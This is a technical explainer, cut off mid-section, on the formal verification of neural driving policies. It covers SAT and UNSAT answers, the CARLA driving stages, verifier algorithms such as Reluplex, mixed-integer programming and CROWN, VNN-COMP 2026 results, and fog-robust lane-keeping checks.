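# Formal verification of learned driving policies, from straight roads to traffic

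## What does it mean to verify a driving policy in stages?

A learned driving policy is a neural network that turns what a car senses, such as camera images and its own speed, into steering, throttle and brake commands. Engineers train these networks in two main ways. In imitation learning, they record an expert driver and adjust the network until its commands match the expert's. In reinforcement learning, the network drives by trial and error, usually in a simulator, and an algorithm adjusts it to earn more of a numerical reward, such as one for making progress without collisions. Neither method produces a list of rules that an inspector could read. Instead, a very large number of learned coefficients determine what the car does in a given situation.

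The usual way to check a driving policy is to let it drive in a chosen set of situations and count the failures. Testing covers only the situations tried, whereas formal verification aims to prove a statement about every situation in a described set. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino et al., 2026) describes verification as proving that an existing program satisfies a formal specification. The paper distinguishes this from falsification, the search for a case that violates the specification. Falsification is good at exposing faults, but failing to find a violation guarantees nothing.

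A proof about a driving policy needs an exact description of the situations it covers. "Driving" is too vague for that, but a straight, empty road can be described exactly. Once there is a proof for the straight road, one can add a turn, then join several turns into a route, then add other cars. These are the four stages, each harder than the last, and a proof at one stage covers only that stage.

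### The vocabulary, on one straight lane

One invented example is enough to introduce the terms. A car 1.8 metres wide drives at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) in a straight lane 3.5 metres wide. Its policy gets two readings: the car's offset *y* from the middle of the lane, in metres, and its heading *θ* relative to the lane, in degrees. Left is positive in both. Ten times a second the policy sets the front wheels to the angle

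*s* = −2*y* − 0.6*θ*

again in degrees, with left positive. A real policy is vastly bigger and is not a straight-line formula, but a reader can check this one by hand.

A property is the precise rule being checked. Suppose the rule is that a car 0.3 to 0.6 metres left of the middle, with a heading within 2 degrees of the lane's direction, must steer right, so that *s* is below zero. A query tells the verifier to search for a violation, which here is an input in this set for which *s* is zero or more. The answer is SAT, short for satisfiable, which means that a violation exists. The verifier returns one as a counterexample, in which the policy steers 0.6 degrees to the left at *y* = 0.3 and *θ* = −2. If the set is narrowed to headings between −0.9 and 2 degrees, the largest value that *s* can take is −0.06, so no input breaks the rule and the answer is UNSAT. Newcomers often misread these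 answers because SAT sounds like success but means that the property fails. A third answer, unknown, means that the verifier ran out of time or that its bounds on the output were too loose to decide. The property may then hold or fail, so unknown is not a weak form of UNSAT.

In the wider set, the violating inputs form a triangle that covers one eighth of the area. Ten random tests would miss it about a quarter of the time. If it covered a thousandth of the area, a thousand random tests would still miss it more than a third of the time. An UNSAT answer rules out violating regions of any size.

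The counterexample, however, shows sensible driving. The car is left of the middle but already points back towards it, so steering slightly left straightens it out. The property is flawed because it constrains a single command without accounting for where the car goes next. Checking single decisions in this way is called open-loop verification. Closed-loop verification covers many decisions and includes the car's motion, so that each command changes the next reading.

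A closed-loop property for the same car might be that, from any start in the wider set, its body stays inside the lane for five seconds, or fifty decisions. The body crosses the line when the offset exceeds 0.85 metres. Between two decisions the car advances one metre, so the offset changes by sin *θ* metres, and with 2.7 metres between the axles the heading changes by about *s*/2.7 degrees. For angles this small the system is very nearly linear, so the worst start must be a corner of the set, in this case *y* = 0.6, *θ* = 2. From there the car drifts out to 0.66 metres after three decisions and then comes back. The closed-loop query is therefore correctly UNSAT, although the open-loop query on the same policy and set was correctly SAT.

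Checking only the corners of the set is not enough for a neural network, because its worst case can lie anywhere inside the set. Dedicated solvers handle this problem.

### The four tasks of 2017

The order of the stages comes from CARLA, an open-source simulator of city driving. *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) introduced the simulator and compared three ways of building a driver. The first was a modular pipeline, in which neural networks interpret the camera image, hand-written rules handle planning and a conventional controller steers. The second was a network trained by imitation on about 14 hours of human driving, and the third was a network trained by reinforcement learning over roughly 12 days of simulated driving. Only the last two are learned policies in the sense used here.

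Each driver had to reach a destination in four tasks of rising difficulty. In the first the destination lay straight ahead, in the second it was one turn away, and in the third, called navigation, it could be anywhere in town. The fourth task repeated the third with moving cars and pedestrians. *Dynamic Conditional Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) reports that this traffic consisted of 50 pedestrians in each town, with 20 vehicles in Town 1 and 15 in Town 2, and that the whole test ran to 1,200 episodes per driver. The learning and tuning took place in Town 1, so Town 2 was new to all three drivers. The table gives the percentage of episodes completed in Town 1 and then in Town 2, both in the training set's weather conditions.

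| Task | Average distance, Town 1 / Town 2 | Modular pipeline | Imitation learning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 200 m / 100 m | 98 / 92 | 95 / 97 | 89 / 74 |
| One turn | 400 m / 170 m | 82 / 61 | 89 / 59 | 34 / 12 |
| Navigation | 770 m / 360 m | 80 / 24 | 86 / 40 | 14 / 3 |
| Navigation with dynamic obstacles | 770 m / 360 m | 77 / 24 | 83 / 38 | 7 / 2 |

None of the three drivers was perfect, even on an empty straight road. The single turn caused severe difficulty for the reinforcement learner everywhere, and for the other two mainly in the unfamiliar town.

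Traffic, on the other hand, lowers the success rate by at most seven percentage points, but the drop is this small because of the scoring. An episode counted as a success if the car arrived within the time that the best route takes at 10 km/h. Collisions were logged but did not end the episode, and the drivers were free to ignore traffic lights. According to the log, the imitation learner in Town 2 hit another car about every 0.6 kilometres, on routes that averaged 360 metres.

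These scores have since been surpassed. *Learning by cheating* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) reported the first 100 per cent on all four tasks, with a policy that learned from a teacher network which could read the true positions of all traffic from the simulator. The original scoring still applied, so a successful episode could still include collisions. A successor benchmark, NoCrash, fails any episode with a collision above a set force. *Affordance-based Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving* (Agarwal, Arora and Schneider, 2021) lists NoCrash results for the policy of Chen and colleagues. In Town 2, it completed 100 per cent of routes on empty roads, 94 per cent in regular traffic and 51 per cent in dense traffic, so traffic makes the task much harder when collisions count as failures. Agarwal and colleagues reached 91 per cent in dense traffic, but their policy received the distance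 and speed of the vehicle ahead directly from the simulator, and they left out pedestrians.

### Driving tests in 2026

*Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) describes Bench2Drive, which also runs in CARLA, as the current default closed-loop benchmark. It has 220 routes, each centred on one awkward event, and *CLEAR* (2026) gives their average length as 150 metres. Bench2Drive sorts results by ability (merging, overtaking, emergency braking, giving way, traffic signs) rather than by the shape of the road, so they no longer show the old stages.

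*BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026) completed 76.2 per cent of these routes, the highest success rate among the published methods it compared. *ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later reported 92.7 per cent by adding explicit driving skills and a safety filter around a policy that completed 75.5 per cent alone. It developed those additions partly on Bench2Drive itself.

Longer routes remain hard. Longest6 v2 has 36 routes of one to two kilometres, each with several critical events. Its main measure, the driving score, has a maximum of 100 and combines distance completed with penalties for infractions. In the comparison by Ling and colleagues, the policy HiP-AD scores 87 on Bench2Drive and 7 on Longest6 v2, and their own method drops from 91 to 36. The benchmarks also differ in traffic, so the drops cannot be attributed to length alone. Huang and colleagues raised one policy's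 score from 25 to 52 on Longest6 routes held back from development. CARLA Leaderboard 2.0 has routes of about 10 kilometres and more than 20 types of hazard, as *Rethinking Language's Role in Efficient VLA for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes.

Another common test, NAVSIM, uses recordings of real traffic and is partway between open-loop and closed-loop testing. The policy produces one plan, which it cannot revise. The software then simulates that plan for four seconds while the other road users repeat their recorded movements.

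Many driving policies output a short path, which a separate controller turns into steering. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that Bench2Drive's default controller often steers towards the next point of the route instead, in more than half of all frames in some scenarios. When they disabled this on a ten-route subset, the driving score of UniAD, a much-cited policy, fell from 53 to 20, while VAD, another policy, still scored 52. A dummy driver that ignored its sensors scored 49 under the default controller. Like these scores, a closed-loop proof applies to a particular loop, including its controller. A proof about the network alone may be of little use for a car whose controller overrides the network's output.

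### The ladder in later work

Some recent research still uses the old stages. In *InDRiVE*, Khanzada and Kwon (2025) tested policies in CARLA's Towns 1 and 2 on four fixed routes: a straight, a loop of right turns, a loop of left turns, and a "two-turn" loop that mixes both across several junctions. They ran each route with 5, 10 and 20 other vehicles within 150 metres. Their scoring was much stricter than in 2017, since they ended the episode as a failure if the car collided, put a wheel over a lane marking, drove in the wrong direction or left the road. They averaged the results over the three traffic densities, so the published figures show the effect of the route but not of the traffic.

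Their policy first learned from a reward for reaching situations in which several models made different predictions about what would happen next, with no reward for driving. At that stage it completed 76.5 per cent of episodes on the straight route in Town 1, 85.5 per cent on the right-turn loop, 75.4 per cent on the left-turn loop and 65.2 per cent on the two-turn loop. In the unfamiliar Town 2, it also did better on the right-turn loop than on the straight route, at 82.1 against 75.0 per cent. After a short further round of training with a reward for avoiding collisions, it completed 100 per cent of Town 2 episodes on both of these routes, 93.6 per cent on the left-turn loop and 85.6 per cent on the two-turn loop. The expected order of difficulty therefore mostly returned with training on the task, so the roads themselves did not determine it.

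The two scores of 100 per cent also fall far short of an UNSAT answer. Khanzada and Kwon ran 50 episodes for each combination of town, route, method and density, but chose from only three random seeds for traffic and five for the starting position, so each combination had at most fifteen distinct seed pairings.

*DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) tested the first step of the ladder more crudely, by having four general-purpose vision-language models drive a real Toyota Corolla around a 127-metre course of cones at no more than 3.5 metres per second. Eight of the eleven attempts failed at the first turn, and only one model, GPT-6 Astra, reached the finish. These models probably had no training specific to driving, so the result is weak evidence about policies trained to drive. It suggests that, for models without such training, the first turn is a marked step up in difficulty.

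### What each stage adds for the verifier

On a straight, empty road, the car's situation can be described by its offset, heading and speed, each within a narrow range. The steering angles stay small and the motion is close to linear, which is why the invented example needed only arithmetic. If the policy works from images, the verifier also needs a description of every image those situations can produce. Even the small images in Khanzada and Kwon's tests contain 128 × 128 × 3 = 49,152 numbers each. This difficulty is present from the first stage, and it often matters more than the shape of the road.

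A turn widens the set of inputs. Headings range over a right angle, the curvature of the road varies, and many policies receive a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. The sharper manoeuvre also makes approximations less accurate. Treating the sine of an angle as the angle itself causes an error of about 0.02 per cent at 2 degrees and 11 per cent at 45. For a proof to be valid, the verifier's bounds must include such errors, and wider bounds make it return "unknown" more often.

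Adding several turns increases the number of possible routes and lengthens the time horizon. At 10 km/h, the speed CARLA uses to set its time limit, the average straight task in Town 1 takes 72 seconds and the average navigation task takes 277. At ten decisions a second, the policy makes 720 decisions in the straight task and about 2,770 in the navigation task. In closed-loop verification, each step starts from the bounds computed for the previous one, so any looseness in those bounds can accumulate along the route.

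Traffic adds vehicles that the policy does not control. If the verifier describes each one by four numbers (two coordinates, a heading and a speed), twenty vehicles add eighty numbers to the state. Perhaps a bigger problem than the size is that the verifier needs an assumption about what the other drivers may do. Without one, almost any no-collision property is false, because another car can always ram a stationary one. If the assumption makes the other drivers too well behaved, the proof may succeed but have little bearing on real streets. The fourth stage therefore depends heavily on an assumption about other people, whereas the main assumptions in the first three concern the car, its sensors and the road.

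Driving and verification do not necessarily get harder together from one stage to the next. Before it had learned the task, Khanzada and Kwon's policy did better on right turns than on the straight. If the policy does not change, the verifier analyzes the same network at every stage, and a long, uneventful road can be harder to verify than a short turn because the bounds must hold over many more decisions. A stage at which the policy drives badly may be the quickest to settle, since one violating input is enough for SAT. If the policy drives almost perfectly, the verifier must either find a tiny failure region or rule out violations over the entire set.

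## How does a verifier decide whether a network can break a rule?

A neural network's worst case may not be at a corner of the input set, so a verifier has to account for every input in the set. Some verifiers divide the network's behaviour into linear pieces and check each one. Others compute limits that the output cannot cross, without working out the output exactly. The strongest current tools do both. In their basic form, all these methods are open-loop, meaning they check the network's outputs without modelling how those outputs affect its later inputs.

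### A policy with two units

Suppose a policy reads one number, the curvature *k* of the road ahead, on a scale from 0 for a straight road to 1 for the sharpest bend the car should handle. A bend of curvature *k* needs a steering command of 2*k*. The policy's actual command, for which *y* now stands, is

*y* = ReLU(2*k*) − ReLU(3*k* − 1.5)

A ReLU unit outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. Real policies have thousands or millions of these units in many layers. In this example, the "steering unit" ReLU(2*k*) alone would steer correctly on every bend, but the "cutback unit" ReLU(3*k* − 1.5) reduces the steering once *k* exceeds 0.5. Training could leave a fault like this if the data contained few sharp bends.

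The property is that the policy must not understeer by 0.3 or more, so a violation is any *k* for which *y* ≤ 2*k* − 0.3. It is convenient to work with the margin

*m* = *y* − 2*k* + 0.3

which is positive when the policy obeys the rule and zero or negative when it breaks it. There are three queries, one for *k* in [0, 0.2], one for [0, 0.5] and one for [0, 1].

This property compares an output with an input, which has been awkward in practice. Most tools read queries from VNN-LIB files, which describe what a counterexample would look like. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the first version of the format did not support such properties. One benchmark worked around this by adding a connection that copies the network's inputs to its outputs. An engineer can also make the margin itself the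 output and check whether it can be zero or less. A second version of the format, released in 2026, removes much of the difficulty.

### Checking case by case

The two ReLUs are the only nonlinear parts of this network, and each is linear in two pieces. Either its input is at least zero and its output equals its input ("on"), or its input is at most zero and its output is zero ("off"). *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification* (Landers and Doryab, 2023) describes how a verifier writes the whole network as linear equations plus one either-or choice for each ReLU. Once the verifier has made every choice, only linear constraints remain, which efficient algorithms can solve.

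Two units give four combinations:

| Steering unit | Cutback unit | Possible *k* | *y* | Can the rule be broken? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | 0 to 0.5 | 2*k* | No, this would need 2*k* ≤ 2*k* − 0.3 |
| on | on | 0.5 to 1 | 1.5 − *k* | Yes, when *k* ≥ 0.6 |
| off | off | 0 only | 0 | No, this would need 0 ≤ −0.3 |
| off | on | none | – | No such input exists |

For *k* in [0, 0.2] and in [0, 0.5], the cutback unit never has a positive output, so the margin is 0.3 throughout and both queries are UNSAT. For *k* in [0, 1], both units can be on. When they are, the violation condition is 1.5 − *k* ≤ 2*k* − 0.3, which holds exactly when *k* ≥ 0.6, so this query is SAT. For example, at *k* = 1 the policy outputs 0.5, but the bend requires 2.

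### Satisfiability modulo theories

A large network has too many combinations to list, so solvers try to avoid most of them. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) is a general technique for problems that mix logical choices with arithmetic. Guy Katz and colleagues adapted it to ReLU networks in 2017 with an algorithm called Reluplex.

Reluplex builds on the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. At first it treats each ReLU's input and output as unlinked variables, and simplex looks for values that satisfy the linear constraints. Reluplex then picks a ReLU whose output is wrong for its input and repairs it. If the repair breaks a linear constraint, simplex adjusts the other values. The process repeats, and Reluplex splits the problem into two cases, one with a ReLU "on" and one with it "off", only when that ReLU has needed repair too many times.

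On the query for *k* in [0, 1], one possible run starts at *k* = 0. Simplex can satisfy every linear constraint there by setting the cutback unit's output to 0.3, although the correct output is 0. Repairing this raises *y* to 0, which is too high to count as a violation, so simplex raises *k* to 0.15. The steering unit should then output 0.3, and repairing that pushes *k* up again. This continues in steps of 0.15 until *k* reaches 0.6, where the steering unit outputs 1.2, the cutback unit outputs 0.3 and every constraint holds. Reluplex returns SAT with *k* = 0.6 as the counterexample, without having to split.

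For *k* in [0, 0.5], the verifier does not need to split either, because the limits on *k* determine that the steering unit is on and the cutback unit is off. The constraints then require 2*k* ≤ 2*k* − 0.3, which is a contradiction, so the answer is UNSAT.

Marabou, the successor that Katz and colleagues published in 2019, accepts other functions made of linear pieces. It also tightens the limits on each unit further, so it can settle more choices before splitting, and it can share a query among several processors. Another solver, NeuralSAT, uses conflict-driven clause learning, a technique from solvers for pure logic. When a combination of choices leads to a contradiction, the solver records that combination and never tries it again.

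### Mixed-integer programming

Mixed-integer programming (MIP) replaces each either-or choice with a switch *d* that must equal 0 or 1. It needs limits on each unit's input first. For *k* in [0, 1] the cutback unit's input, *z* = 3*k* − 1.5, lies between −1.5 and 1.5. Four inequalities then fix its output *r*:

*r* ≥ 0,  *r* ≥ *z*,  *r* ≤ 1.5*d*,  *r* ≤ *z* + 1.5(1 − *d*)

Setting *d* = 0 gives the "off" case, where the output must be 0 and *z* cannot be positive. Setting *d* = 1 gives the "on" case, where the output must equal *z* and *z* cannot be negative.

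The solver then minimizes the margin. On [0, 1] the minimum is −1.2, at *k* = 1, so the query is SAT, and the minimum also gives the size of the worst violation. On [0, 0.5] the minimum is 0.3, so the query is UNSAT. To avoid trying every setting of the switches, a MIP solver first lets each *d* take any value from 0 to 1. This turns the task into an ordinary linear program, which is fast to solve. Its minimum is never higher than the true minimum, so if it is positive, the property holds. Otherwise the solver starts fixing switches at 0 or 1.

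SMT and MIP solvers give exact answers, but Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) note in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* that these solvers usually scale poorly, in part because they make little use of graphics processors. This is a serious problem for checking neural networks, which have grown large in great part because they run on graphics processors.

### Limits instead of cases

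Bound propagation pushes the whole input set through the network at once. Its simplest version is interval arithmetic, in which every quantity has a lowest and a highest possible value. For *k* in [0, 0.2] the calculation runs as follows:

- The steering unit's output lies in [0, 0.4].
- The cutback unit's input lies in [−1.5, −0.9], so its output is 0.
- The command *y* therefore lies in [0, 0.4], and the required steering 2*k* also lies in [0, 0.4].
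- The margin *y* − 2*k* + 0.3 lies between 0 − 0.4 + 0.3 = −0.1 and 0.4 − 0 + 0.3 = 0.7.

The interval [−0.1, 0.7] includes zero, so the answer is unknown, even though the true margin is 0.3 for every *k* in the set. The lower bound of −0.1 combines *y* = 0, which happens only at *k* = 0, with 2*k* = 0.4, which happens only at *k* = 0.2, and no single road has both curvatures. Landers and Doryab's survey identifies this as the general weakness of intervals: they ignore how quantities depend on each other, so they can overestimate the range enormously.

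CROWN, which Huan Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018, keeps the dependence on the input. Instead of two numbers, it bounds each quantity by two linear functions. If a ReLU's input *z* lies between *l* and *u*, there are three possibilities, which Li and colleagues set out:

- If *u* ≤ 0, the output is exactly 0.
- If *l* ≥ 0, the output is exactly *z*.
- If *l* < 0 < *u*, the unit is undecided. Its output is at most *u*(*z* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*) and at least *αz*, where *α* can be any number from 0 to 1.

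For *k* in [0, 0.2], neither unit is undecided, so CROWN replaces the steering unit with 2*k* and the cutback unit with 0. The margin becomes 2*k* − 2*k* + 0.3. The *k* terms cancel before any numbers are substituted for *k*, leaving 0.3, which proves the property. The same calculation proves it for [0, 0.5].

On [0, 1] the cutback unit is undecided, with *l* = −1.5 and *u* = 1.5. Its output is at most 0.5(*z* + 1.5), which equals 1.5*k*. This gives *m* ≥ 2*k* − 1.5*k* − 2*k* + 0.3 = 0.3 − 1.5*k*, whose lowest value is −1.2 at *k* = 1. A negative lower bound does not prove a violation, since the bound might be too pessimistic, but running the policy at *k* = 1, where the bound is lowest, confirms that the margin is −1.2.

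In a multilayer network, CROWN starts at the output and works backwards, replacing one layer at a time with its linear bounds until only the input remains. To compute a lower bound on the output, it uses the lower line for each unit that raises the output and the upper line for each unit that reduces it. The method first needs the range of every unit's input, which it can find by running the same procedure on the part of the network that leads up to that unit. One backward pass takes about as much computation as a gradient, the basic operation in training. Li and colleagues state as a theorem that the true output cannot lie below the resulting bound.

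The choice of *α* can decide whether a proof succeeds. Suppose the rule instead limited oversteer by requiring *y* to stay below 2*k* + 0.1. The distance to a violation is then 0.1 plus the output of the cutback unit, and the lower bound is 0.1 + *αz*. With *α* = 0 the bound is 0.1 and the proof succeeds on all of [0, 1], but with *α* = 1 the bound falls to −1.4 at *k* = 0 and the proof fails. A refinement called alpha-CROWN adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent, the same kind of search that trains networks, to make the bound as tight as possible.

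Even with the best slopes, the bound can be too loose to settle the question. Suppose a policy contains the cutback unit twice, once subtracted and once added back. The two copies cancel, so *y* = 2*k* and the true margin is 0.3 everywhere. But the lower bound on [0, 1] uses the upper line for the subtracted copy and the lower line for the added copy. The best lower bound on the margin is then −0.45, at *α* = 0.5, so the verifier returns "unknown". Redundant or nearly cancelling units are common in trained networks, so this looseness matters for them too.

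If the whole range of *m* is positive, the query is UNSAT. If the whole range is zero or below, every input in the set is a violation, so the query is SAT. If the range includes both, the bounds don't settle the query, but an actual counterexample would show that it is SAT. Under the formal definition in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026), a verifier reports a violation exactly when the entire computed output range is unsafe. Taken literally, this would pass the policy on [0, 1] because the policy steers safely at *k* = 0.2, but a range that is only partly unsafe has to count as undecided.

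### Branch and bound

When the bounds are too loose, the verifier can split the problem into smaller ones and bound each of those, a method called branch and bound. Interval arithmetic failed on [0, 0.2], but after one cut at 0.1 it gives a margin of at least 0.1 on each half, which proves the property for the whole set. Repeated cuts can also locate the edge of a failure region more precisely.

Cutting up the input set works well when there are few inputs. In the example, interval arithmetic succeeds on any piece of [0, 0.5] narrower than 0.15, so four pieces are enough. A policy with ten inputs that needed four pieces along each would have about a million boxes to check, and this method could not handle a policy that reads a camera image. A verifier can instead split on undecided ReLUs. For the policy with the duplicated cutback unit, a single split at *z* = 0 is enough. Both copies output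 0 on one side of the split and *z* on the other, and the margin is 0.3 in both cases.

The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN joins these ideas together. Li and colleagues, who belong to the team behind it, describe its usual order of work for control problems:

1. It looks for a counterexample with projected gradient descent, a search that starts from many inputs, moves each in the direction that reduces the margin and keeps it inside the permitted set. If this finds a violation, the answer is SAT.
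2. If not, it makes one pass of bound propagation. If the margin's lower bound is positive, the answer is UNSAT.
3. If that is inconclusive, it begins to split. It discards every piece on which the bound proves the property, searches the others for counterexamples and splits them again.
4. If time runs out with pieces left over, the answer is unknown.

The tool is fast mainly because a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at the same time. Where the cuts fall also matters. The simplest method is to cut the widest side of the box. It is usually better to multiply each side's width by the size of its coefficient in the linear bound and cut the side with the largest product, because that input has the most influence on the bound.

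The "beta" in the name refers to how the tool handles splits on ReLUs. A split might tell the verifier that *z* ≥ 0 in one branch, but plain bound propagation cannot use that condition. Beta-CROWN uses it by subtracting *βz* from the quantity it is bounding, with *β* zero or positive. Where *z* ≥ 0, this never raises the quantity, so any lower bound on the result is also a valid lower bound on the original. The tool searches for the *β* that gives the best bound. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the developers report a further addition, Clip-and-Verify, which removes the parts of a piece where the bounds already rule out a violation. They say it can reduce total running time by more than half on some control problems.

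### Sound and complete

A verifier is sound if it never declares a set safe when the set contains a violation, and complete if, given enough time, it always reaches SAT or UNSAT. The comparison below is for ReLU networks and assumes exact arithmetic.

| Method | Sound | Complete |
|---|---|---|
| SMT (Reluplex, Marabou) | yes | yes |
| Mixed-integer programming | yes | yes |
| Interval arithmetic, one pass | yes | no |
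| CROWN or alpha-CROWN, one pass | yes | no |
| Branch and bound (alpha-beta-CROWN) | yes | yes, if it can split every undecided unit and solve the remaining linear problems exactly |
| Search for counterexamples alone | cannot give UNSAT | no |

Marzari and colleagues attach the same condition to alpha-beta-CROWN's completeness. They list two other tools, PyRAT and nnenum, as sound only, but the tools' developers describe them as complete for ReLU networks. Such labels often depend on which settings are assumed. Completeness also assumes unlimited time, so with a two-minute limit any of these tools may return "unknown".

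### Why the worst case grows exponentially

Each undecided ReLU can double the number of cases, so *n* of them give up to 2ⁿ combinations. In the worst case, an exact method may have to examine a large share of these. ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions, has been a standard test since Reluplex. Each network has 300 ReLUs, so there are up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations.

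Better engineering probably cannot remove this growth entirely, because the problem is NP-hard. A method that was fast on every ReLU network would also give fast solutions to thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. One is 3-SAT, in which the task is to set each variable to true or false so that every clause in a list, such as "*a* or not *b* or *c*", is true. A 3-SAT problem can be turned into a verification query by building a network that checks the clauses. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the unit ReLU(1 − *a* − (1 − *b*) − *c*) outputs 0 when the example clause is true and 1 when it is false. For each variable, the expression ReLU(*a*) − ReLU(2*a* − 1) is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between, so the query can rule out values between true and false. The query is then SAT exactly when all the clauses can be true together. The competition includes 100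 networks built on this principle. Their answers are known in advance, so they can expose mistakes in the verifiers.

Most queries are much easier than the worst case, because the verifier only has to split undecided units into cases. The same curvature policy has no undecided units on [0, 0.5] and one on [0, 1]. A narrow input set leaves most ReLUs fixed on or off, while a wider one makes more of them undecided. Ten more undecided units can multiply the number of cases by about a thousand. Because a turn involves a wider input set than a straight road, even an open-loop query about a turn may take far more computation.

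### The tools in 2026

An annual competition, VNN-COMP, runs the leading verifiers on the same queries and on hardware of equal cost. In 2026 the main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 queries, each with a time limit. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. The table shows the four best tools out of thirteen, plus a deliberately simple one called SuperSimple.

| Tool | SAT | UNSAT | Share of queries decided | Penalized answers |
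|---|---|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 1,182 | 1,982 | 94% | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,161 | 1,947 | 92% | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,093 | 1,586 | 79% | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 998 | 1,639 | 78% | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 1,007 | 544 | 46% | 14 |

Alpha-beta-CROWN also won in 2025, when NeuralSAT came second and PyRAT third. Marabou did not take part in either year, so these results do not show how it compares. The newcomer Vibecheck combines most of the techniques above. Two people at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

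SuperSimple searches for counterexamples and then tries CROWN and alpha-CROWN, without branching. It found 85 per cent as many violations as the winner but only 27 per cent as many proofs. Part of that gap arose because it took part in only 17 benchmarks, by the organizers' count. Still, the comparison suggests that violations are often easy to find and that much of the work in branch and bound goes into proving that there are none.

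Verifiers have become much faster on small networks. When ACAS Xu was new, its queries took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 queries within a limit of 116 seconds per query; 139 were UNSAT and 47 were SAT. The ACAS Xu networks each have five inputs and about 13,000 parameters, comparable to a policy that receives a few measurements of the car's position and speed.

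A network's size alone no longer determines whether a verifier can handle it. Alpha-beta-CROWN also proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters. However, the sets of images in such queries can be extremely small. In a benchmark about camera movement, the best tools solved 99 of 100 queries, but the camera moved by amounts such as a hundredth of a millimetre or turned by 0.00025 degrees. A proof over such a small set would be of little use by itself for a policy that drives from camera images. In a benchmark on recognizing traffic signs, where every pixel can change slightly, the winning tool found violations in 36 of 45 cases, and no tool proved any case safe. Those networks use units that output only plus or minus one, so the result may be weak evidence about ReLU networks.

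### How far to trust an answer

Anyone can check a SAT answer by running the network on the counterexample, but rounding can change the result. In exact arithmetic, the counterexample *k* = 0.6 is correct because *y* and 2*k* − 0.3 both equal 0.9. In double precision, which is usual in scientific computing, *y* comes out about 10⁻¹⁶ too large and the violation disappears. In single precision, which is common for neural networks, the violation reappears. The 2026 competition therefore gave full points to counterexamples that missed the output condition by no more than 0.0001, but did not let them overturn another tool's UNSAT answer.

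One benchmark concerned adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a distance from the one ahead. Ladner and colleagues report that alpha-beta-CROWN answered all 50 queries, with 16 SAT, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each found 17 SAT. The tools must therefore have given opposite answers to at least one query, yet neither side lost points. The disagreement probably came from a borderline counterexample of the same kind as *k* = 0.6. A verified driving rule should include a safety margin much larger than the rounding error, so that such cases do not matter.

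UNSAT answers are harder to check. The organizers accept one unless another tool produces a valid counterexample, so an unsound answer can go unnoticed. SobolBox declares UNSAT when its samples and optimization find no violation, a method its developer acknowledges is not sound. On ACAS Xu it gave 115 such answers without a penalty, and although they may all be correct, they are not proofs. On a benchmark of small vision transformers, the tool ACT reported all 200 queries as UNSAT, while the next best tool managed 123. ACT may use a better method for these networks, or it may have an error. It is hard to tell which from this benchmark, because its designers had removed most cases with known violations.

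The competition's organizers count missing counterexamples together with wrong answers when they assign penalties. The 955 penalties of one early-stage tool, Agate, came at least partly from a bug in how it wrote its counterexamples to file. A verifier is a large program with bugs, and a proof about a driving policy depends on that program being right. Some researchers are therefore building verifiers that write out each UNSAT proof for a separate, simpler program to check. The organizers say they want to make such proofs compulsory in the longer term.

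## What can be proved about keeping a lane?

For a policy that drives from camera images, the input set must be narrow enough for the verifier's bounds to stay useful, but wide enough to include real road conditions such as fog. In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) built such a set and used it to check four steering policies in fog, at night and in low sun. The car only has to follow its lane at a constant speed.

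### Four policies on two roads

The car is a simulated Tesla Model 3 in CARLA. A conventional controller holds it at 8.94 metres per second (20 mph), and the policy sets only the steering, five times a second, from a single front camera. The car drives a highway loop in both directions, and an urban arterial (a main road through a town) with tighter bends and a lap of 2.3 kilometres. A hand-written controller takes over at the arterial's two intersections. Ghalan and colleagues exclude these stretches from every measurement, so the results cover straights and bends but not turns at intersections.

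Each road has two policies. The "clear-trained" policy learned only from clear conditions, while the "mixed-trained" policy learned from clear, fog, night and low sun. A verifier needs a small network, but small networks are hard to train well, so training took two steps. First, a large "teacher" network learned to imitate the hand-written controller. Whenever the teacher drifted off the lane while driving, the controller's correct recovery was added to the training data. A small "student" network then learned from the teacher in the same way, and only the students went to the verifier.

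The students have three convolutional layers, two fully connected layers and between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLUs. The largest is almost as large as its teacher, which has about 107,000. Images of 84 × 28 pixels were enough on the highway, but the arterial students needed larger ones to pass their driving tests. Where a student needed more capacity, Ghalan and colleagues recommend widening its layers. Adding depth instead, with the same number of ReLUs, made the bounds 2.3 to 3.7 times wider.

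### One number for the strength of the fog

Verifiers usually consider the set of images produced by changing each pixel of an image independently by some small amount. If this set is large enough to include a night-time image, it also includes many images that no camera could produce. The policy may well fail on some of those, but such failures would be irrelevant to driving at night.

Ghalan and colleagues instead render the same view twice, from exactly the same camera position, once in clear conditions and once in, say, full fog. They then blend the two images:

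*x*(*s*) = *x*_clear + *s*(*x*_fog − *x*_clear),  with *s* between 0 and 1

A pixel with brightness 0.3 in the clear image and 0.7 in the foggy one has brightness 0.5 at *s* = 0.5. The strength *s* determines the brightness of every pixel, so the verifier has one unknown instead of thousands. Cropping and shrinking are linear operations, so doing them before or after the blending gives the same result.

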